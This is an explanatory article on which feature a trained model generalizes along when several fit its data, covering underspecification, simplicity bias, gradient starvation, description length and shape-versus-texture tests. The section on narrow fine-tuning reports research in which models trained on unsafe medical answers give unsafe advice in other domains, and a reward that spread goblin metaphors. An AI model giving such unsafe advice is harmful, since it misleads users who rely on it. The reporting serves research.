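# Which feature a trained model generalizes along when several fit its training data

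## Why training data can leave the choice of feature open

Machine learning systems learn their behavior from examples. In the simplest case, a developer collects inputs and labels each with the correct output. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. But the developer wants the model to behave well on inputs outside this collection. Carrying learned behavior over to new inputs is called generalization, and how a model generalizes depends on which features it has come to use. A feature is any property of an input or output that a model could base its behavior on, such as the language of a sentence, the texture of a surface, or the politics of a speaker.

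Training examples usually contain several features at once. Most photographs of elephants show both the animal's outline and its skin, so an image classifier (a model that names what a picture shows) can get every training picture right by using either shape or texture. Features that always, or nearly always, occur together in the training data are confounded. The intended feature is the one the designers wanted the model to follow, and any other feature that fits the same data is unintended. Confounding matters only when a new input has one of the features without the other.

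### Two features and four rules

Suppose each input can have feature A, feature B, both, or neither. The training data contain only inputs with both features, labeled 1, and inputs with neither, labeled 0. A rule assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training data fix two of the four labels, which leaves 2² = 4 rules that fit the data perfectly.

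| A | B | Label in training | Rule "A" | Rule "B" | Rule "A and B" | Rule "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the two bottom rows. Text has the same gap. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that when two tokens (words or pieces of words) always occur together in the same order, a model can attribute relevance to either one or to both.

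Collecting more examples of the same two kinds does not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after seeing the data are

P(rule 1 | data) / P(rule 2 | data) = P(data | rule 1) / P(data | rule 2) × P(rule 1) / P(rule 2).

All four rules predict every training label equally well, so the ratio P(data | rule 1) / P(data | rule 2) stays at 1 however many examples there are. The learner therefore ends with the same preference among the rules that it started with. Mislabeled examples don't change this, because each error counts equally against all four rules. A single example with A but not B would eliminate two of the rules, and a second with B but not A would leave only one.

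For example, a very small model might compute the score w_A·A + w_B·B + c and answer 1 when the score is positive. Plain gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because A and B have equal values in every training example, both weights change by the same amount at each step, and the difference w_A − w_B keeps its initial value. This difference is also the gap between the scores of an input with only A and an input with only B. Which of these inputs scores higher therefore depends only on the starting weights.

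Training data for large language models can also fit more than one rule. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which each training example gives two numbers and an answer, with the first number two below the answer and the second two above it, as in f(10, 14) = 12. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example, but on f(17, 5) the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave the answer based on the first number in 65.3% of such test cases and the answer based on the second in 34.7%, so a network need not follow one rule in every case. Averaging the two numbers would also have fitted all the training data, and would give 11 here, but the model never did that, since the two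 shares add up to 100%. It is hard to tell whether the model used the first number more often because of its position or its script, because Gao and colleagues wrote the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

A model can also strongly favour one of the features that fit. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, trained a small network to sort movie reviews into positive and negative. Every training review of one sentiment contained the word "film", and none of the other did. On test reviews that combined the word with the opposite sentiment, the network got 19.7% right, so it classified about four in five by the word. Next they added training reviews of the "film" sentiment that lacked the word, so that the word alone no longer predicted the label. A network could still fit the data by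 using sentiment for every review, or by using sentiment only when "film" was absent and the word otherwise. Accuracy on the same test rose to 30.1%. The network did better, at 84%, when trained only on reviews without "film". Adding a missing combination therefore does not always push a model toward the intended feature.

### Underspecification and inductive bias

This condition is generally called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Held-out accuracy is the standard check in machine learning, but it can't distinguish the four rules in the two-by-two example, because the held-out set contains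 the same two combinations and all four rules score 100% on it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures the degree of underspecification based on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on other inputs. By that count, the example has a degree of four.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The models performed similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to bring out a particular behavior. This difference helps distinguish underspecification from cases where an unintended feature predicts the training labels better than the intended one. For example, doctors' ink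 marks around suspicious skin lesions reflect judgments that may rest on information outside the image. A learner that maximizes accuracy has to use such marks, so one would expect every seed to produce the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, a model that followed the intended feature would have scored just as well, but nothing in the pipeline favored it.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying puzzle in *The New Riddle of Induction*. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t then supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, his solution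 was that people favor predicates they have often projected in the past. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a machine learner without bias likewise has no basis for classifying a case it has not seen. In the table above, an even vote among the four surviving rules ends in a tie on both unseen rows.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that any prediction about new cases rests on assumptions about how the data are structured, since logic alone does not tie unseen data to seen data. In a neural network, some of those assumptions come from the architecture. For example, many networks consist of units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, so they can only compute functions made of straight pieces. If such a network is trained on points along the curve y = x², it will continue in a straight line beyond the last of them. Rocha, Dutra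 and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, attribute this limit to the architecture rather than to a shortage of data. The optimizer and the starting weights also contribute assumptions. Nobody can yet predict the combined effect for a realistic model, and according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), developers still match training methods to datasets largely by trial and error.

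### The stages of training

Language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, and a program, a person or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Preference training uses comparisons between responses to the same prompt and shifts the model toward the ones a judge preferred.

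Every stage of training can confound features. Demonstrations share their writers' habits, and a reward applies to a whole response, including properties nobody meant to reward. Each stage also starts from the previous stage's weights, so what a model learned earlier is part of its inductive bias later.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this inherited bias was strong but a little data could override it. The researchers trained models to choose crews for trading ships. Before that, some models had read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others had read documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew. On test cases where the two conflicted, the models usually followed the motive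 they had read about. Those with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those with the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164) with cases that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other group fell from 92% to 46%. The setting is artificial and the training pipeline is much shorter than a commercial one, but the result fits the two-by-two example, where a few examples from the missing rows have more effect than any number from the rows already filled.

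### Narrow fine-tuning as an extreme case

Narrow fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one limited kind, such as unsafe answers to medical questions. In the table, let A be "the user makes a request" and B be "the request belongs to the trained domain". Every training example has both features and shows the trained behavior, so only one row is filled instead of two, and eight of the sixteen rules fit. These include "A and B", which produces the behavior only within the domain, and "A", which produces it for every request. The data contain no requests from outside the domain, so no example counts against either rule.

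Training measures error only on the new examples, so a model won't necessarily learn "only here". Its behavior on other requests often changes too, because the same weights produce both, even when it already behaved well there and nothing in the new data calls for a change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that unsafe behavior learned on medical questions carries over to advice about do-it-yourself repairs when training updates all of a model's layers, whereas updating only the last three can preserve the medical behavior without that transfer. A restricted solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not seem to find it easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one harmful fine-tuning run and found no strong alternative that fitted the training data as well while behaving better elsewhere.

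Models can generalize in ways that designers tend not to expect. A model may carry over the surface form of its training examples, such as a language, a format or a favorite word. It may also adopt a trait or cause that would explain the examples. A generally careless adviser would write careless medical answers, so a model trained on such answers may become careless on other topics too. Similarly, a model trained on outdated bird names may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

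Behavior trained in one context can also spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in a commercial product, where the company had rewarded a playful style only under the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward turned out to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. As mentions of these creatures increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained each of four behaviors under fifteen different system prompts, in two models, and found that a behavior sometimes stayed confined to its prompt and sometimes spread widely.

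### How researchers identify the feature

Researchers cannot tell from the original training data which feature a model follows, so they have to construct inputs or datasets that distinguish the candidates. A conflict test uses inputs on which confounded features point to different answers, like f(17, 5). It measures a preference between those features, but the model may be following a third feature confounded with one of them. A suppression test removes or obscures a feature and records how far performance falls. It can show that a model is able to manage with the remaining features, but not which features it prefers when all are available. In planted-feature studies, researchers add a feature or arrange where it occurs, as Dasgupta and colleagues did with "film", so that they know exactly how well it predicts the label. Data interventions compare models trained on deliberately different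 examples. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples and kept the rest of the training the same, so the change in behavior can be attributed to those 164 examples.

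## Theory: simplicity, availability and description length

When two rules fit every training example, the learner's inductive bias decides between them. Theories of feature choice try to describe that bias in neural networks. Some follow gradient descent step by step to find which feature gains influence fastest. Others count how many settings of the weights produce each rule, or measure how much information it takes to state a rule and correct its mistakes. All of them relate to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple rules when complex ones fit as well or better. The theories often predict that a network will use the same feature, but they differ on what would change that outcome.

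### Gradient descent and the size of a feature

In the linear model described earlier, gradient descent treated features A and B alike because they had the same size. Suppose instead that A has the value 3 when present and B has the value 1, and that both are 0 when absent. The model computes the score w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B. The target is 1 for inputs with both features and 0 for inputs with neither. To reduce the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight by

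learning rate × (target − score) × value of the feature.

The error is the same for both weights, so w_A moves three times as far as w_B at every step. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a start from zero, the weights are 0.15 and 0.05 after one step, 0.225 and 0.075 after two, and they approach 0.3 and 0.1. A then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the score and B contributes 0.1. Size counts twice, once in how far the weight moves and once when the weight multiplies the feature, so influence grows with the square of size:

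share of A = s_A² / (s_A² + s_B²) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

An input with only A scores 0.9 and an input with only B scores 0.1, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the model follows the rule "A". If the features could take opposite signs, A would also outweigh B when they conflicted, by 0.9 to 0.1.

Size in this sense depends partly on how someone chose to record the data. If B were recorded in a unit one-tenth as large, its values would be ten times as large and it would carry 100/109 of the score, or 92%. *Adaptive scale-invariant online algorithms for learning linear models* (2019) describes this dependence on units as a well-known problem with gradient descent. *Fitting very flexible models* (2021) makes the same point about least-squares models with more parameters than data, and recommends treating the scale of each feature as part of the analyst's choice of method.

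The effect depends on redundancy. If the data include enough inputs on which A and B differ, a single pair of weights fits best, and rescaling B only rescales its weight. This may explain a result that seems to contradict the calculation. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) summarizes work by Hermann and colleagues on availability, meaning how easily a given model can extract and use a feature. Linear models in that work showed no bias toward the more available feature, but nonlinear models did.

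The starting weights also matter. Because w_A always moves three times as far as w_B, the quantity w_A − 3w_B never changes. If earlier training had left w_B at 0.5 and w_A at zero, training on the same data would end at w_A = 0.15 and w_B = 0.55. B would then contribute 0.55 and A only 0.45, even though A is larger.

Depth can make a model rely much more on the larger feature. Suppose each weight is a product of two factors, w = u·v, as in a simple two-layer network. The gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. If all the factors start at 0.01, w_A grows about 3,300-fold by the end of training, while w_B grows 15-fold, the cube root of that. B ends up contributing about 0.15% of the score instead of 10%.

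*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2019) analyzes which perfect fit gradient descent reaches in models like this one. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) explain in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* that large starting weights lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and small starting weights to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example, minimizing the sum of squares gives the 90/10 split, while minimizing the sum of absolute values gives w_A = 1/3 and w_B = 0, so B has no influence.

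### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. The error signal for an example is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. A model 99.99% confident in the right answer receives a signal 5,000 times weaker than one at 50%. If a network becomes confident by using one feature, little signal remains to teach it another. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues called this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

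They considered a class in which every example has feature A and a fraction λ also has feature B, with neither feature appearing in the other class. In a network with one hidden layer, the strength β of B grows at the rate

λ · z / (1 + e^(z(α + β))),

where α is the strength of A and z is the weight from the hidden layer to the output. As α grows, the denominator grows exponentially and B's progress slows. The researchers proved that when the network reaches confidence 1 − δ on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with only B is at most

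1 / (1 + e^(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If one example in ten has B, a network that is 99.99% confident on the training class can be at most 72% confident when given B alone. If one in a hundred has it, the limit is 52%, even though B never occurs in the other class. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated and that A starts with a large enough lead.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these pictures classified similarly altered test pictures perfectly, but got only 43.2% of the original pictures right. It had evidently learned to classify by brightness instead of by the animals' features. The researchers attribute this to brightness appearing more often than features such as whiskers. But brightness is also large and easy to compute, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency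 from the effects of size and ease of computation.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the network's representation of the training data, and let z_j* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening i lowers the final response to j. The paper proves that the stronger of two weakly coupled features starves the weaker one in two-class problems with cross-entropy. The proof covers very wide networks whose behavior is nearly linear in their weights, so it does not establish the effect for ordinary networks.

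In a small demonstration from the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap that a line could pass through, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

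If confidence removes the error signal, limiting confidence should let a network learn more features. *Gradient Starvation* tests this with a penalty on large output scores. The task was to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, with color matching the label in 80% or 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. When only color was visible, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned color, but the penalized network had also learned enough about shape to outweigh it. The evidence is weaker because the researchers tuned the settings using the test environment. Also, a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could match at most 75% of them. Color therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did, and ordinary training could favor color even without starvation.

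The paper also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book by following the arrows. On the starvation account, learning the arrows is harmful only because, once the network follows them perfectly, no error remains from which it could learn chess.

### Random parameters and simple functions

Gradient descent may not be the only source of the bias. Even if someone drew a network's weights at random and kept the first draw that fitted the data, some rules would turn up more often than others. An example is the small model with the score w_A·A + w_B·B + c. If both features have size 1 and w_A, w_B and c are drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, about 15% of draws fit the training data. Of these, 31.5% compute "A", 31.5% compute "B", 27.4% compute "A or B" and 9.6% compute "A and B". The four rules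 fit equally well, but they occupy different shares of weight space. If A has size 3 instead, the shares for "A" and "B" become 60% and 9%.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the same question in a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output, and could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of its inputs. In a sample of ten billion such networks, some functions came up repeatedly, and all of those were simple. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The researchers estimated from the shape of the distribution that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only a small part of that range directly.

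Their argument for why this happens rests on a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and a and b are constants for the network. K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. If a were 1 and two functions both had the highest probability the bound allows, the one with a description ten bits longer would be about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) less likely. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

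To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from Chiang and colleagues for a weaker claim, that networks with random weights perform well on test data as long as they fit the training data. But test accuracy cannot show whether randomly drawn networks and those trained by gradient descent rely on the same feature when the features conflict.

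Teney and colleagues also questioned whether the bias is inherent to neural networks. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured complexity in three ways: how rapidly the output oscillates, what order of polynomial describes it, and how well it compresses. Networks built from ReLUs, whose functions are made of straight pieces, nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With other activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit), such as sine or the hyperbolic tangent, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard parts of modern networks, tended to make the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, tended to make them more complex. Adding more units per layer did not affect complexity.

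These differences persisted after training and changed which feature a network used. Teney and colleagues placed a colored band beside each image of a handwritten digit and made the target number proportional to both the digit and the color intensity. They scaled the inputs to the activation functions, which controls how complex a network's functions tend to be. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity relied on color, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate setting. So a network's designers can change which of two fitting features it learns without changing the data. However, this test used small networks. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the researchers showed only that an untrained GPT-2 produces repetitive, compressible text and that changing its activation functions alters how compressible the text is.

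In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. The algorithm found functions almost identical to the standard ones for image classification, but for several other tasks it found functions that favor more complex solutions and perform better. ReLU may therefore be popular because of the problems on which people have tested networks.

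### Description length

The accounts so far concern rules that all fit. In practice a simple unintended rule often fits slightly less well than the intended one, and a theory has to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do this with the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset when they already have the inputs. You could first send a rule and then whatever is needed to correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

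cost of the rule + sum over examples of −log₂ P(correct label | input, rule).

The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 100 bits and is always right. If the shortcut assigns 90% probability to its answers, encoding each label takes 0.15 bits when the shortcut is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, an average of 0.47. After N examples, the total description length is 10 + 0.47N bits with the shortcut and still 100 bits with the intended rule. The two totals are equal near N = 192. The shortcut's total is shorter with 100 examples, at 57 bits, and much longer with 1,000, at 479. If the shortcut is instead right 99% of the time and assigns 99% probability to its answers, it adds only 0.08 bits per example, and its total stays shorter until about 1,100 examples.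 If both rules are always right, errors add nothing to either total, and the shortcut's stays 90 bits shorter for any number of examples.

The same calculation applies to the earlier experiment on trading-ship crews. If a model kept the motive it had read about, encoding the 2% of examples that contradicted it would take an average of about 0.14 bits per example across the fine-tuning set, or 1,160 bits in total. The theory therefore predicts that the model will switch to the opposite motive if specifying that motive takes fewer than 1,160 bits. Charter-following fell much further than profit-seeking, so on this account the opposite motive must have taken a different number of bits to specify in each case. Nobody can yet calculate these numbers for a language model.

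Marty and colleagues estimated the description lengths of rules for small networks. They trained a network on data in which only one feature predicted the label and recorded how much higher its error was during training than at the end. The sum of this excess error is the description length of the rule, so a rule that the network learns from few examples has a short description. They then trained new networks on data with several features and checked when the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another.

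In one test, the shape of a digit always matched the label and color matched it 75% of the time. Networks followed color when trained on little data and shape when trained on a lot. In a second test, shape matched the label 85% of the time, and a network could do better only by memorizing 100 watermark patterns that indicated how to interpret the color. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and used the watermarks when they had more. More data can therefore lead a model away from the intended feature if a complicated unintended one predicts the labels better.

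Across the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory's quantitative predictions, but the test used only small networks and simple images, because estimating a single description length requires training many networks from scratch. The networks also moved gradually between features, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Since the researchers measured description length by the network's learning speed, the result shows that how quickly a network learns each feature in isolation predicts which one it will use when several fit the data. It does not explain why one feature is quicker to learn than another.

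### What pretraining makes cheap

A pretrained model already represents many features, and Marty and colleagues note that this shortens the description of rules that use them. If pretraining reduced the intended rule in the example from 100 bits to 30, the switch to it would come after 43 examples instead of 192. At less than 10 bits, the intended rule would be favored from the start. Pretraining could just as well shorten the description of the shortcut.

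Lippl and Lindsey worked out this effect exactly for networks in which each weight is a product of two factors. Let p be the strength that pretraining gave a feature, plus a small constant that depends on how the output layer starts, and let w be the weight that the feature receives in fine-tuning. Among all perfect fits to the new data, gradient descent finds the one that minimizes the sum over features of

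p · q(2w/p), where q(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x·arcsinh(x/2).

Giving a feature a weight of 1 adds about 13.2 to this sum if p is 0.001, 0.93 if p is 1, and 0.10 if p is 10. Using a strong pretrained feature therefore adds much less to the sum than using a new one.

Under the formula, two redundant features of equal size share the output in proportion to their pretrained strengths. At the minimum, a small increase in either weight must add the same amount to the sum. That amount is 2·arcsinh(w/p) per unit of weight, so w/p must be equal for both features. Strengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%. With strengths of 1 and 0.001, the nearly new feature gets 0.1%.

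The formula also describes how many features a model will use. Over any small range it behaves like w^m · p^(1−m), with m between 1 and 2. When m is near 2, the model relies on many of its strong pretrained features. When m is near 1, it selects only a few features, mostly regardless of what it learned before. In between, it tends to select a few of the features it already has, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. This occurs in these networks when the pretrained features are moderately weaker than the new task requires.

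They looked for the same pattern in image classifiers that learned 98 categories and then had to distinguish two others. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. The network then used fewer dimensions of its internal representation than before, nearly all of them from pretraining. Vision transformers showed this pattern without any shrinking, and rescaling their weights made them perform worse. The theory covers only shallow networks and cannot explain why the two architectures differed.

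Fine-tuning can reuse a feature only if the network kept it during pretraining. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that networks keep only a few of the useful features in their data. Their example has two features and four groups of inputs, which no straight line can classify perfectly. The best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest group and needs only one feature to classify the other three. A network that keeps only that feature cannot later solve the tasks that depend on the other one, even though its training data included those tasks. The argument assumes that pretraining leaves some errors and that fine-tuning only recombines existing features. How far it applies to a large language model is uncertain, but it means that broad pretraining data do not guarantee that the intended rule will be easy to learn during fine-tuning.

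### Rival measures of simplicity

A serious objection to all these accounts is that "simple" has several meanings. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists measures based on how fast a function oscillates, how many straight pieces it has, how much it varies, and how early in training a network learns it, and notes that they are not equivalent. A parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in a string is odd, shows how much measures of simplicity can differ. It has a very short description, but changing any digit reverses the answer, so it oscillates as fast as a function can. Parity is hard for ordinary networks to learn, which is why *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses it as a complex feature.

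Description length also depends on the language used. "Grue" needs a longer definition that mentions a time if the language has words for green and blue, but "green" needs the longer definition if the basic words are instead "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the time, green after). A network's architecture and pretraining have a similar effect because they determine which features it can use directly. Marty and colleagues accept that a rule's description length is relative to the learner. This makes the theory more accurate for a given network, but a person can't tell which rule is simpler from the wording.

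In some settings the measures agree. Teney and colleagues found that their three measures were closely correlated in untrained networks, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several others were correlated, with some differences. The agreement weakens in larger models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, smoothed the activation functions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which should make the functions it computes simpler. An older measure, based on how much the output changes between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while a measure that compared sensitivity to coarse and fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues point out that the older measure can't be used to distinguish a complicated function from a simple but steep one, because either can produce a large change in output.

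Networks may also favor simple features as a side effect of some other bias. They tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, and averages before finer statistical patterns. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, stresses that these are separate findings and suggests that the real bias might be toward patterns that occur often in the data, which may happen to have simple descriptions. Frequency cannot be the only factor, since size and starting weights changed the outcome in the calculations above while frequency stayed fixed. Predictivity does not fully determine which features a network uses either. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image networks can rely on a few components of coarse detail even when the many components of fine detail predict the label better.

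### Results that would count against each account

If researchers call a feature simple only after seeing that a network relies on it, no result could prove them wrong. For a useful test, they have to measure each feature's size, description length or strength before training a network on data that several features fit, and then change one of these properties while holding the others as constant as possible.

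| Account | Change to make | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | Enlarge one of two redundant features without adding information | Reliance does not move toward the enlarged feature |
| Gradient starvation | Limit how confident the network can become | The neglected feature develops no further |
| Random parameters | Compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data | They follow different features in conflict tests |
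| Description length | Add data on which both rules are always right | Reliance moves to the costlier rule |
| Pretrained strength | Weaken one feature before fine-tuning | The model relies on it as much as before |

The accounts also differ about variation between training runs. If trained networks resemble random draws, the fraction of runs that learn each fitting rule should match that rule's share of weight space. In the small example with features of sizes 3 and 1, this means about one run in eleven should follow B, whereas gradient descent from weights near zero should follow A almost every time.

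Many well-known results fit every account, so they cannot settle such disagreements. In one experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on images of a digit joined to a photograph ignored the photograph, although either part was enough to predict the label. The networks may have relied on the digit because its signal was larger, because learning it left too little error signal for learning the photograph, or because it had the shorter description.

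## Conflict tests on image classifiers: shape against texture

Shape and texture are among the most thoroughly studied confounded features in machine learning. Researchers test which one a classifier uses by showing it images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### The test and its first results

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with conflicting shape and texture by style transfer, which adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the surface patterns of another. Style transfer describes surface patterns by how often small visual elements occur together, regardless of position. They took 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They combined these into 1,280 images and left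 out 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same category.

They showed the images to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The test produces a single number:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape decision and "elephant" is a texture decision. Any other answer does not count.

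Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks recognized. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but these look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the poor results could have causes other than a bias toward texture.

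People's preference for shape starts early. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found in 1988 that young children who learn a name for an unfamiliar object tend to extend it to objects of the same shape, rather than the same size or texture. A single named object has all three features, so a child could extend the name by any of them, just as a model could fit confounded training data with any of several rules. The children's preference for shape is therefore an inductive bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that children aged four to six choose shape in about 88% of decisions on the conflict images.

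### Where the networks' preference comes from

Most ImageNet photographs can be classified from small details alone. A network that can only use windows of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70% of them.

The researchers then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. On these stylized images, the small-window network's score fell to 10%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still learned to score 79%. Its shape bias after this training was 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape. But texture no longer predicts the label in stylized images, so we can't infer from this result which feature the network would learn if both fit.

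Geirhos and colleagues also found that the network trained on stylized images was more robust to most kinds of noise and changes in contrast, which they attributed to its use of shape. Their other results make this explanation less certain. On a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, training on stylized images alone gave an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the 76.7 from ordinary training. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered the score to 69.3, so the variety of the training data may have helped as much as the preference for shape.

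Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of the preference for texture. They first tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. In one test, they trained networks on images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, to identify either the large letter or the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter.

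Data augmentation, or randomly altering training images, had the largest effect. A standard form crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A small crop often loses the outline but keeps the texture, so shape becomes a worse predictor of the label. When Hermann and colleagues cropped the center of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random changes in color, blur and noise also raised it. With all of these, plus larger crops and longer training, the network reached 62.2%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Such alterations can change both how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, so the experiments do not separate predictivity from availability.

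The training objective and the architecture mattered less. Across four objectives that do not use category labels, ResNet-50's shape bias ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%. The highest figure came from SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture. But a network trained on category labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the objective probably doesn't explain SimCLR's high figure. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

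Networks that classify by texture still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify the shape or the texture in conflict images. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer got the shape right 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so a network can extract a feature and lose part of it before producing its output.

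### Objections to the conflict images

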